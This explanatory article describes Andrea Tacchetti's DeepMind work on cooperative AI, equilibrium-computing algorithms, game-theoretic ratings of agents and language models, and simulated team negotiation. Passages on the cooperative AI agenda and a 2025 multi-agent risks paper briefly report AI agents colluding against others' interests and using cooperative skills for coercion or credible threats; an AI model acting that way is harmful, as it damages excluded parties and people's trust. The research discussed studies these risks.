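# Andrea Tacchetti's work on cooperative AI and multi-agent evaluation at DeepMind

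## Tacchetti, DeepMind's game theory team and the cooperative AI agenda

Andrea Tacchetti is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Most of his published work there concerns situations in which several learning systems, or learning systems and people, affect one another's results, such as playing the board game Diplomacy, bidding in an auction or deciding how to share out money. Two papers give the background to this work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research devoted to helping people and machines cooperate. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) summarised the recent work of DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team. Tacchetti co-wrote the team's summary but not the cooperative AI agenda.

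### Career

Tacchetti came to cooperative AI from neuroscience. Before graduate school he worked at CERN, in an engineering section that handled equipment controls. He then took a doctorate at MIT under Tomaso Poggio, a computational neuroscientist. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *Tomaso Poggio* profile lists him as a past graduate student and includes several papers they wrote together. They studied how a visual system recognises the same face or action from different viewpoints, and his 2018 thesis is titled *Learning Invariant Representations of Actions and Faces*. Joel Leibo, a co-author from that period, also went to DeepMind and later helped write the cooperative AI agenda.

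Less is documented about Tacchetti's present job. On an undated copy of his personal website, he gives his position as staff research scientist and writes "I work on Safety for Gemini", referring to Google's family of large AI models. The site's publication list stops at 2022, but Google announced Gemini only in 2023, so the line about safety must date from 2023 or later. He is also listed as a contributor to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on one generation of those models. The list covers more than 3,000 people in random order and doesn't give their roles. It confirms that he worked on Gemini, but the only evidence that he worked on safety is his own description. The list also includes Allan Dafoe, Ian Gemp and Kevin McKee, who are mentioned below.

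The bibliographic database entry *Andrea Tacchetti* lists at least 31 papers between 2013 and 2025, the latest on language models that stand in for people in group decisions. The doctoral thesis is the only single-author work on the website's list. Readers therefore have to infer Tacchetti's views on cooperation from joint papers, and can seldom tell who contributed which idea.

### Learning agents and games

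Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in a shared environment. Each agent's surroundings then include the others, which keep changing as they learn, so a policy that brought high rewards early in training may bring very low ones later.

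Game theory provides terms for describing where such learning might end up. A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. With two players, the payoffs fit in a table. Each further player adds a dimension, and researchers call the result a payoff tensor. The tensor grows quickly, and ten players with ten actions each already have ten billion combinations. Dafoe and colleagues give the best-known small example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs below (the row player's payoff comes first).

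| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting in either case, and so does Column, so both get 0 when they could have had 1 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Formally, the strategies $s^*$ are an equilibrium if $u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $s_{-i}^*$ is the other players' strategies. An equilibrium can be bad for the group. Here the players' total payoff is 0 out of a possible 2, and the price of anarchy measures this kind of shortfall.

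The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Theorists understand two-player zero-sum games far better. Linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently, the equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and if there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one each player chooses. With more players or mixed motives, these properties no longer hold. There may be many equilibria, two players aiming at different ones can both do badly, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing if the others play something else.

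A shared signal can help with that. In a correlated equilibrium, a random draw recommends an action to each player, and each does best by following the recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. A traffic light at a crossroads works roughly this way.

In all of this, the rules of the game are fixed. Mechanism design is the study of what rules a designer should write so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. The textbook case is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay if they do, so nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. Economists call rules with this property incentive compatible.

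### The 2020 agenda

Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and seven co-authors at DeepMind wrote their agenda for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They defined cooperative AI as AI research aimed at helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted a precise definition because they feared that the term would otherwise expand to include related ones such as "trustworthy" and "beneficial" AI.

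Part of their case was that multi-agent research had concentrated too much on games of pure conflict. Its celebrated results came from chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker, where cooperation is impossible. Such games are unusual. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each if only the ranking of outcomes matters, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The researchers also sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call keyword sorting a rough proxy, but misfiled papers alone are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

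The agenda is built around four capabilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions), and its small games show why having one does not make up for lacking another. In one game, two researchers choose between problems C and D. One strongly prefers C, and the other will work on either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher does not know about this preference, the two may pick different problems and both lose. Understanding the other's payoffs is enough for the flexible researcher to prevent this.

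It is not enough in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each gain 1 if they hunt stag together and 0 if they hunt hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. Even when both know this, they may choose hare out of caution. Communication solves this problem, because a hunter who announces "stag" and expects to be believed has every reason to hunt stag.

Talk fails in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, because a driver can pretend not to have heard. Commitment works, because if one driver can credibly bind themselves to going straight, the other can do no better than swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the commitment has to be conditional. If one player promises to cooperate unconditionally, the other does best by defecting and getting 1.5. But if one player is bound to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating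 and 0 by defecting.

Few players can bind themselves that precisely, but institutions can help. Dafoe and colleagues use the word broadly to include conventions such as driving on one side of the road, norms that people enforce by disapproval, and formal arrangements such as contracts, voting rules and auctions. Some institutions change the payoffs. Others connect one game to the next, so that a player who defects today loses more in later rounds than they gained by defecting.

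The agenda also distinguishes between an individual perspective and a planner perspective. Researchers taking the individual perspective try to make one agent better at cooperating, for example a self-driving car that can tell whether a pedestrian has noticed it. Those taking the planner perspective work on a population's rules to improve its overall welfare, for example by calculating congestion charges. Tacchetti's papers on auctions and redistribution take the planner perspective.

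Cooperative AI also differs from alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what their users or designers intend. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a human principal sits above a machine and the human's wishes have priority. Cooperative AI addresses the "horizontal" problem between two or more principals whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given. The distinction seems broadly right, since two perfectly aligned assistants, each serving its own user, can still deadlock in a negotiation. But the two fields overlap, because an agent needs to learn what people want for either purpose. Dafoe and colleagues place preference learning under "understanding" while noting its importance for alignment.

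They acknowledge the downsides. A group that cooperates well can harm those it excludes, as firms do when they collude on prices. Many of the skills used in cooperation also serve coercion. An agent that understands another's needs also understands its weak points, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Cooperation and coercion can't always be separated, because punishment often sustains cooperation, as the penalty for breaking a contract does.

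In response to these worries, the authors hypothesize that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare overall. They give three reasons. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, so harm comes only from second-order effects. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. And in both biology and history, larger cooperative structures seem to have outdone smaller parasitic ones. The hypothesis depends heavily on the gains being broadly distributed. The second argument barely applies if one company or state gets a much better negotiator than everyone else, and the authors say that it applies best to coercion that merely transfers wealth. The appeal to history is weaker still, because it is based on the structures that survived and largely leaves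 out what happened to those they absorbed. These arguments largely leave the balance of effects an open question, as the authors acknowledge.

The agenda soon gained the support of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which Gemp and colleagues describe as an independent body set up to advance it across disciplines. In 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, which starts from failures of cooperation, whereas the 2020 agenda started from opportunities for it. The paper distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal hinder each other; conflict, in which agents with mixed motives fail to achieve the gains available to them; and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of others. It also identifies seven risk factors, among them information asymmetries, commitment problems and selection pressures. Much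 of this was already in the 2020 agenda, but collusion, which appeared there in a section on downsides near the end, is now one of three headings for the whole subject.

### The team's 2022 overview

Gemp and colleagues' overview has 27 authors and reads as an inventory of one team's work. It classifies multi-agent problems along seven axes: the number of players (from two to infinitely many), whether any of them are human, how closely their incentives align, whether the environment's states are discrete or continuous, how the game unfolds over time, how much the players can observe, and whether the inspiration comes from game theory, evolution or sociology. A project can fall almost anywhere on these axes. Diplomacy, for instance, has seven players with mixed motives and a board that everyone can see.

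The team's research falls into eight areas. The overview cites 97 works, and six of the entries name Tacchetti.

| Research area | Examples | Cited papers that name Tacchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria and other solution concepts | Nash and correlated equilibria, games with infinitely many players | Approximating Nash equilibria in many-player games; Diplomacy |
| Multi-agent skills | Team formation, coordination with strangers, imitation, language | Diplomacy; reducing the price of anarchy |
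| Shaping outcomes | Auctions, agents that set rules or incentives | Learned auction rules; two papers on mechanism agents |
| Evaluating players and strategies | Rating methods, football analytics | None |
| Ideas from biology and sociology | Evolution, learning driven by social interaction | None |
| Machine learning problems recast as games | Finding the main directions of variation in a dataset | None |
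| Test suites and benchmarks | Simulated football, Diplomacy, open-source game software | Diplomacy |
| Research "for good" | Cooperative AI, a study of statistical discrimination | None |

A mechanism agent, in the third row, is a trained agent that sets or applies the rules under which others act. The overview uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify individual contributions, but author order gives a few hints. Tacchetti is first author on the auction paper and last author on three others, the one on the price of anarchy and both on mechanism agents. In machine learning, the last author is often a senior researcher who guided the project, though this convention doesn't prove that he did so here. The six entries are also an incomplete record of his multi-agent work. They omit a 2018 paper on predicting the behaviour of interacting agents and a 2022 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of redistribution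 rules designed with AI, both of which he lists on his website.

Four people co-wrote both the agenda and the overview: Yoram Bachrach, Edward Hughes, Kate Larson and Kevin McKee. Tacchetti is connected to the agenda through citations and co-authors. Dafoe and colleagues cite the paper on no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages, as a sign of growing interest in mixed motives and again among methods for finding common ground. In discussing mechanism design, they also cite a work on designing auctions with deep learning under the tag TSG+19. The tag matches the 2019 auction paper by Tacchetti, DJ Strouse, Marta Garnelo, Thore Graepel and Bachrach, which is almost certainly the one they meant. Graepel and Bachrach, who both co-wrote the agenda, also worked on the Diplomacy paper.

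The overview gives cooperative AI one paragraph, in its last section before the conclusion. Gemp and colleagues call cooperation between AI agents and their peers a key part of their motivation, repeat the four capabilities, and mention traffic and pandemic preparedness as problems that might benefit. Most of the rest of the overview describes work with other aims. The team developed algorithms for two-player zero-sum games, the setting that the cooperative AI agenda was meant to steer researchers away from. It also worked on automated advice for football coaches and recast a standard calculation in linear algebra as a game between vectors. Dafoe and colleagues had argued that names such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" fail to communicate the social goal of the research, and the name of the Game Theory & Multi-Agent team included both terms.

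Not everything the team produced was cooperative AI, and Tacchetti was not one of that field's founders. His papers overlap with the agenda most clearly where they deal with mixed motives and the design of rules. The equilibrium algorithms are less closely related to it, since a method that finds a Nash equilibrium will find mutual defection as readily as a better outcome.

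## Algorithms that compute equilibria and rate agents

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so it is clear which one to expect. Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, has three. With the payoffs below, each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both get nothing if they crash.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
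| Row goes straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If one driver is certain to go straight, the other should swerve, so there are two Nash equilibria, one favouring each driver. In the remaining equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin to decide whether to swerve. Against an opponent who swerves half the time, swerving gives an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, and going straight gives ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75, so neither driver can do better by changing. But they crash a quarter of the time, and their combined average is 1.5, compared with the 2 they would get if they never crashed.

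If each driver aims for the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and crash. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a game has several Nash equilibria, theory alone does not predict which will occur. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

The drivers do better with a shared signal than with the coin tosses. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability ⅓, and privately tells each driver what to do. Each driver gets (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 1 on average. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying yields 1.5 and disobeying yields 1. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying and disobeying both yield 0.75 on average. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, though only just.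 The instructions must also be private, because a driver who learned that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. Their conditions are linear in the outcome probabilities, so linear programming can find one. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, which makes the probability of each outcome a product of one unknown per player, or seven unknowns in a seven-player game. A looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, only requires that no player would gain by deciding, before hearing the signal, to ignore it.

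The problem is worse in large games because a game with $n$ players and $m$ actions per player has $n m^n$ payoffs, which may be too many for a computer even to store.

### ADIDAS

In *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021), Gemp, Bachrach, Tacchetti and six colleagues presented ADIDAS (average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling). The algorithm approximates a Nash equilibrium without writing out the game's full payoff table.

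The algorithm needs a measure of how far a set of strategies $x$ is from equilibrium. It uses

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_k \left[ u_k(\mathrm{BR}_k, x_{-k}) - u_k(x_k, x_{-k}) \right],$$

where $\mathrm{BR}_k$ is player $k$'s best response to what the others are doing. Each term is the amount that one player could gain by switching alone. (Dividing by the number of players gives the average in the name.) No term can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both drivers in Chicken always swerve, each could gain 0.5 by going straight, and the measure is 1.

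A search that adjusted the strategies to reduce this number from an arbitrary starting point could get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium, and in a game with several equilibria the starting point would determine which one it found. ADIDAS deals with both problems by temporarily changing the game. It adds a bonus for randomness to every player's payoff, equal to $\tau$ times the entropy of the player's strategy, where entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. When $\tau$ is very large, the bonus outweighs the original payoffs, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose uniformly at random. The algorithm starts there with $\tau = 100$ and halves $\tau$ each time the estimated incentive to deviate, including the bonus, falls below a threshold. If all goes well, each new equilibrium is close to the last one, so the strategies need only small adjustments at each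 step.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proved in 1995 that in almost all games this path is unique and ends at a single Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium. The method therefore also determines which equilibrium to return. This choice is largely a convention, although human players sometimes seem to follow a similar path as they learn a game.

Between reductions of $\tau$, ADIDAS improves the strategies by gradient descent. It computes which small changes to the probabilities would reduce the measure fastest and takes a small step in that direction. For each player, the step balances raising that player's own payoff against reducing what the others could gain by deviating.

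Computing the direction exactly requires the full payoff table, so ADIDAS estimates it by drawing one action for each player from the current strategies. For every pair of players, it then looks up the payoffs for all combinations of their actions, keeping the other players' actions fixed at those drawn. With seven players and 21 actions, this takes fewer than (7 × 21)² = 21,609 entries per step. The algorithm could run for about 580,000 steps before its lookups equaled the number of entries in the table.

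Sampling introduces a bias, which Gemp and colleagues illustrate with a small game. One safe action always yields 0. The opponent's coin toss decides which of two risky actions yields 1 and which yields −2. The safe action is best on average because the risky ones average −0.5. But after any single toss, one of the risky actions looks best, so an algorithm that reacted only to single samples would never pick the safe one. The entropy bonus reduces the error by keeping some probability on every action, and ADIDAS also averages its payoff estimates over recent steps, but some bias remains. Gemp and colleagues prove convergence for a version with exact gradients, under several assumptions about the path, but have no such proof for the version that samples.

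The case for the full algorithm therefore depends on experiments. The largest applied ADIDAS to a game in which each of seven players chose one of 21 trained bots to play the board game Diplomacy for them, with win rates as the payoffs. The full table has 7 × 21⁷ entries, about 12.6 billion, but only 888,030 are distinct because the test treated the seven seats as interchangeable. Estimating all of these win rates to reasonable precision would still take over 100 million games. ADIDAS brought the estimated incentive to deviate below 0.03 in under 100 steps, using less than 2.5% of those games. It gave more weight to bots from later in training, as one would hope.

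In a smaller version with five bots, the table had only 330 distinct entries, and sampling with ADIDAS took about five times as much play as filling in the whole table would have. A variant without the entropy bonus got stuck at a point that was not an equilibrium, which supports using the bonus.

The team also tried Colonel Blotto, in which players divide coins between battlefields. For a version with four players and 66 possible divisions, one leading solver would have needed an estimated 53,000 hours. Another solver, running on a far larger game than those in its original tests, reduced the incentive to deviate to 0.066 in 101 minutes. ADIDAS got it lower in about three minutes. Simpler learning rules, which shift each player towards actions that would have worked better in the past, also did well on some Blotto games. On a six-player game known to be very hard, one of these rules diverged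 and another stalled, while ADIDAS made substantial progress.

### The Neural Equilibrium Solver

Some learning algorithms have to solve many small games, often one at every training step, so a solver that takes an unpredictable amount of time or occasionally fails is a serious bottleneck. In *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, Marris, Gemp, Tacchetti and three colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, the Neural Equilibrium Solver, to solve such games in a single pass. It mainly computes correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which also yield Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

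The program takes the payoff table as input, along with settings for the kind of equilibrium the user wants. It first adds a constant to each player's payoffs and multiplies them by a positive number, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. This way, the network doesn't have to learn that a game with payoffs in pounds has the same equilibria as the same game in pence.

The network also does not have to learn that the order of the strategies is irrelevant. Reordering the strategies or swapping the players should rearrange the solution in the same way and change nothing else. Marris and colleagues guarantee this by building the network from operations that do not depend on order, such as sums and averages over strategies. A two-player game with eight strategies each can be relabeled in 2 × (8!)² ways, so each training example stands for more than three billion equivalent games. The number of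 parameters does not depend on the number of strategies, so the same network can handle games of other sizes.

For each player, the network outputs a weight for every possible deviation. A fixed formula turns these weights into a probability for each outcome, making outcomes less likely when players would gain from heavily weighted deviations. If a deviation is still too profitable under these probabilities, training increases its weight. Checking this requires only the payoffs, so the network can be trained on randomly generated games without solutions from another solver.

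The user can ask for the equilibrium with the highest welfare (measured, for example, by the players' total payoff), the one closest to a target distribution (measured by relative entropy), or a combination of the two. Welfare alone may not settle the choice. In Chicken, every crash-free outcome gives the drivers a total of 2, so many correlated equilibria tie for the highest welfare. Choosing the most even distribution among them breaks the tie and gives the three-way draw described above.

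The network solved a batch of 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds, while a conventional solver took about 0.05 seconds to solve one. The table below shows how much players could gain by ignoring the recommendations. A gain of zero means a perfect coarse correlated equilibrium, and the "random" column gives the result of choosing among all outcomes with equal probability.

| Strategies per player | Random | Network trained on this size | Network trained on 8 × 8 games |
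|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1006 | 0.0274 | 4.4445 |
| 8 | 1.0043 | 0.0163 | 0.0163 |
| 16 | 0.8861 | 0.0173 | 0.0000 |
| 32 | 0.7376 | 0.0215 | 0.0000 |
| 64 | 0.5864 | 0.0288 | 0.0000 |

The results in the last column are weaker than they look, because on larger games the 8 × 8 network finds an equilibrium, but often not the one the user asked for. With 16 strategies, its distance from the requested solution was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.003 for a network trained on that size. With 32 or more strategies, the conventional solver failed, so there was no solution to compare against. On smaller games, the network did about four times worse than random. The authors suggest training on a mixture of sizes. A harder limit is that the network needs the whole payoff table as input, so it cannot handle the huge games for which they built ADIDAS.

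*Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* (Goktas, Parkes and colleagues, 2023), on which Tacchetti is the last author, extended the idea to games in which one player's choice restricts what the others can do, as when countries share an emissions cap. One network proposes a solution, a second searches for profitable deviations from it, and each improves against the other. In simulated exchange economies, the method came closer to equilibrium on average than two standard algorithms. It also reproduced most of a known analysis of emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol, but gave the wrong type of equilibrium in two regions. The researchers think this happened because the right and wrong answers there are nearly identical.

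### From equilibria to ratings

In the Diplomacy test, the bots were the strategies. The equilibrium showed which bots a sensible player would use, so it was already a kind of rating. Tacchetti did not co-write the main papers on equilibrium ratings, but several of them are by his co-authors on the solver papers.

The usual alternative is Elo, the rating system used in chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $1/(1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400})$. This assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between rock and paper, even though paper always wins. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) tested Elo on a similar cycle that earlier research had observed among two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen.

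| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) beats AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging instead. Two imaginary players each choose a program to compete for them, and the method computes the Nash equilibrium of that game. If the game has several equilibria, the method uses the one with the highest entropy. A program's rating is its expected result against the equilibrium mixture. With these win rates as payoffs, the mixture is 62.5% value-network AlphaGo, 12.5% policy-network AlphaGo and 25% Zen. Each program wins exactly half its games against this mixture, so all three get the same rating.

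Elo and Nash averaging both give rock, paper and scissors equal ratings, but only Elo's ratings predict that every match will be even. Adding a second copy of scissors to the tournament also raises rock's Elo rating, because rock then has more opponents it can beat. Under Nash averaging, the two copies share the weight that one had before, and the other weights and all the ratings stay the same.

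Equal ratings can also be informative. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used Nash averaging to choose opponents for testing simulated football teams. Only three of the ten candidates received any weight, and those three had different styles and beat one another in a cycle. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) argues that strategies in a cycle should receive equal ratings. It extends the method to more players by using coarse correlated equilibria. However, if a single strategy beats all the others, the equilibrium may put all its weight on it and leave the rest without a rating. The paper suggests several fixes, such as approximate equilibria that keep some weight on every strategy.

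### Rating language models

Public leaderboards for language models have mostly used Elo or the closely related Bradley–Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, people submit prompts and vote for the better of two answers, so popular kinds of prompt count for more, and anyone can submit the same kind many times. Developers also have an incentive to enter near-copies of a model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) compares each copy to a lottery ticket, because with a finite number of votes, one of the copies may rank highest by luck.

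In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a method whose ratings don't change when exact copies of a strategy are added, for any number of players and any mix of interests. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it when everyone else follows a coarse correlated equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no rating is positive. To choose the equilibrium, the method makes the largest rating as small as possible, fixes the ratings that cannot go lower, and repeats this for the rest. Each round is a linear program, and the ratings are unique even when the equilibrium is not.

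They applied it to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, as a game with three players. Two choose models and compete on score, and the third chooses the task and gains by picking one that separates the two models. On data from August 2024, four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They tied because each was strong at something different, such as writing code or summarising. These models are now old, but the same reasoning would apply to any group of specialists.

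Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built a similar game for 17 models and 500 prompts, and solved it by adapting ADIDAS's measure of the incentive to deviate. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model's Elo rank had dropped sharply by 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500. This is good evidence that the equilibrium ratings are robust to copied prompts. The experiment is poor evidence about which model was best, because Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers. Liu and colleagues warn that it may be biased toward its own output and that the results are not an objective ranking.

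The drawback of that resistance is that a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models largely determines the equilibrium ratings, so performance on the many ordinary prompts has little effect. This may make the ratings more useful to developers who want to know where the best models differ than to someone choosing a model for everyday use. The guarantee also covers only exact copies. Near-copies still had some effect on the rankings, though the effect grew gradually. Two identical models with slightly different vote counts would also look like different strategies, so equilibrium ratings may not remove the lottery-ticket problem.

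The most recent paper, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single leaderboard with a set of winners for each prompt, task or group of users, chosen using an equilibrium. Its argument against Bradley–Terry scores comes from voting theory. Even if every voter ranks the models consistently, the majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no list of scores can represent that. The paper's method, NashEval, trains a network to map the context directly to the equilibrium, much as the Neural Equilibrium Solver maps payoffs to an equilibrium. It also corrects for voters seeing only a few of the models in any one context.

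### Limits of equilibrium solutions

Some games have no good equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a solver that selects the equilibrium with the highest welfare still returns it. Even a shared signal doesn't help, because a player told to cooperate always gains by disobeying.

A rule for selecting an equilibrium can miss better ones. In symmetric games, Gemp and colleagues restricted ADIDAS to equilibria in which all players use the same strategy. That makes sense for rating bots, whose scores should not depend on which player's role they are given. In Chicken, though, the only such Nash equilibrium has each player toss a coin to decide whether to swerve, so they crash one time in four.

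High welfare does not guarantee fairness either. An equilibrium in which the same driver always gives way has the same total payoff as one that treats both drivers alike. The target set by the user determines which one the Neural Equilibrium Solver returns. Marris and colleagues warn that if a powerful and unethical actor can influence the game, the gains from some equilibria could come unfairly at other players' expense.

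A rating based on equilibrium play describes how a model would do against opponents who follow an equilibrium, but real players may not. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports matches between ten language models and exact equilibrium strategies in 27 solved games. The best model almost always chose an action that the equilibrium also uses, and it did about as well as the equilibrium strategy. But none of the models randomised in the equilibrium's proportions.

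In their 2022 overview of the team's work, Gemp and colleagues write that in settings with many players or mixed motives, equilibria guide strategic play but "do not necessarily provide a full-answer". They give this as a reason for also training agents in particular skills, such as negotiating and forming teams.

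## Simulations of prediction, team formation, negotiation and reward sharing

An agent that has to work with others benefits from knowing what they will do next. Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, trained a neural network to predict this. It represents a game as a graph, with a node for each agent and object and links from each node to the agents it might affect. At each step, the network computes a message along every link, combines the messages that reach each agent, and predicts that agent's next action. The researchers trained it on 500,000 recorded episodes of agents playing simple grid games. They then put a copy inside agents that were still learning and gave them its predictions as an extra input. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, an agent with the predictions reached a score of 25 after about 600,000 steps, compared with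 about a million without them. With four players, the figures were about 500,000 and a million. The agents could already see the whole board, so the network helped by putting information they already had into a more useful form. Their teammates were fully trained experts, so the experiment did not test whether a group of beginners would also learn faster together.

### Forming teams and dividing the reward

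Agents may also have to choose their partners and agree on how to share what they earn. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents to do both in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Tacchetti is not one of the nine authors.

Their agents play a weighted voting game. Each agent has a weight, and a team succeeds if its members' weights add up to at least a threshold. Only one team can form. Its members share a fixed reward, and everyone else gets nothing.

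Weight is a poor guide to bargaining power in such games. If two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a majority requires 50, any two parties can govern together, so the small party is as useful a partner as either large one.

The Shapley value measures this kind of power. Suppose that the agents join a team one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining:

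$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_\pi(i))\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\pi$ ranges over the orders in which they can join, $S_\pi(i)$ is the set of agents that join before $i$, and $v$ is 1 for a group that reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose agent A has weight 4, agents B and C have weight 2 each, and the threshold is 5.

| Order of joining | Running total | Agent that gets the credit |
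|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 6, 8 | B |
| A, C, B | 4, 6, 8 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 6, 8 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 4, 8 | A |
| C, A, B | 2, 6, 8 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 4, 8 | A |

A gets the credit in four orders out of six, so its share is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. A holds only half the total weight, but B and C cannot succeed without A. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including equal shares for interchangeable agents and nothing for an agent that never adds anything.

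Bachrach and colleagues built two versions of the game. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent names a team and proposes a split. If every member accepts, the game ends and they get their shares. If anyone declines, either a new round begins with another random proposer or the game ends and nobody gets anything. In Team Patches, agents move around a 15 × 15 grid, stand on coloured patches and set the share they demand. Agents on the same patch have a deal once their combined weight reaches the threshold and their demands total no more than the reward. With a threshold of 15 and a reward of 7, agents of weight 7 and 8 have a deal if they demand 3 and 4, but not if they both demand 4, because the total would exceed the reward.

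Five agents trained together for 500,000 games, each learning only from its own reward. The threshold was 15 and the weights varied around 6, so a team usually needed three members. For the main comparison, the researchers used 150 sets of weights for training and 50 new ones for testing.

Bachrach and colleagues compared the trained agents in Propose-Accept with hand-written bots. One bot proposed and expected shares in proportion to weight, and a stronger one used Shapley values. A trained agent playing with four other trained agents won 20.3% of the reward on average. In its place, the weight-based bot won 17.8% and the Shapley-based bot 18.5%. (Five agents sharing one reward cannot average more than 20%, so 20.3% is slightly too high for an average over all positions, but the gaps are larger than that error.) The bots' opponents had trained alongside them and might have learned their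 habits, but the Shapley-based bot still won only 18.8% against agents that had trained with the weight-based bot instead. The bots were simple, and the researchers say that a carefully tuned one might beat their agents. With learning, though, nobody has to write a new bot for each set of negotiation rules.

In both versions, the agents' average winnings were close to their Shapley values. This is weak evidence of a specific match, because agents with similar weights often have similar power, and any roughly equal division then fits well. The fit was worst where power was most unequal. There, strong agents got more than weak ones but less than their Shapley values. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley values did not remove the discrepancy, so it probably came from how they learned to bargain rather than from misjudging their own strength. The match also holds only for averages over many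 games, because in any single game the agents outside the winning team get nothing.

Starting position on the grid also affected an agent's share. When the heaviest agent started far from the patches, the others had time to form a team without it, and its share fell sharply. The Shapley value does not capture this effect because it does not depend on who arrives first.

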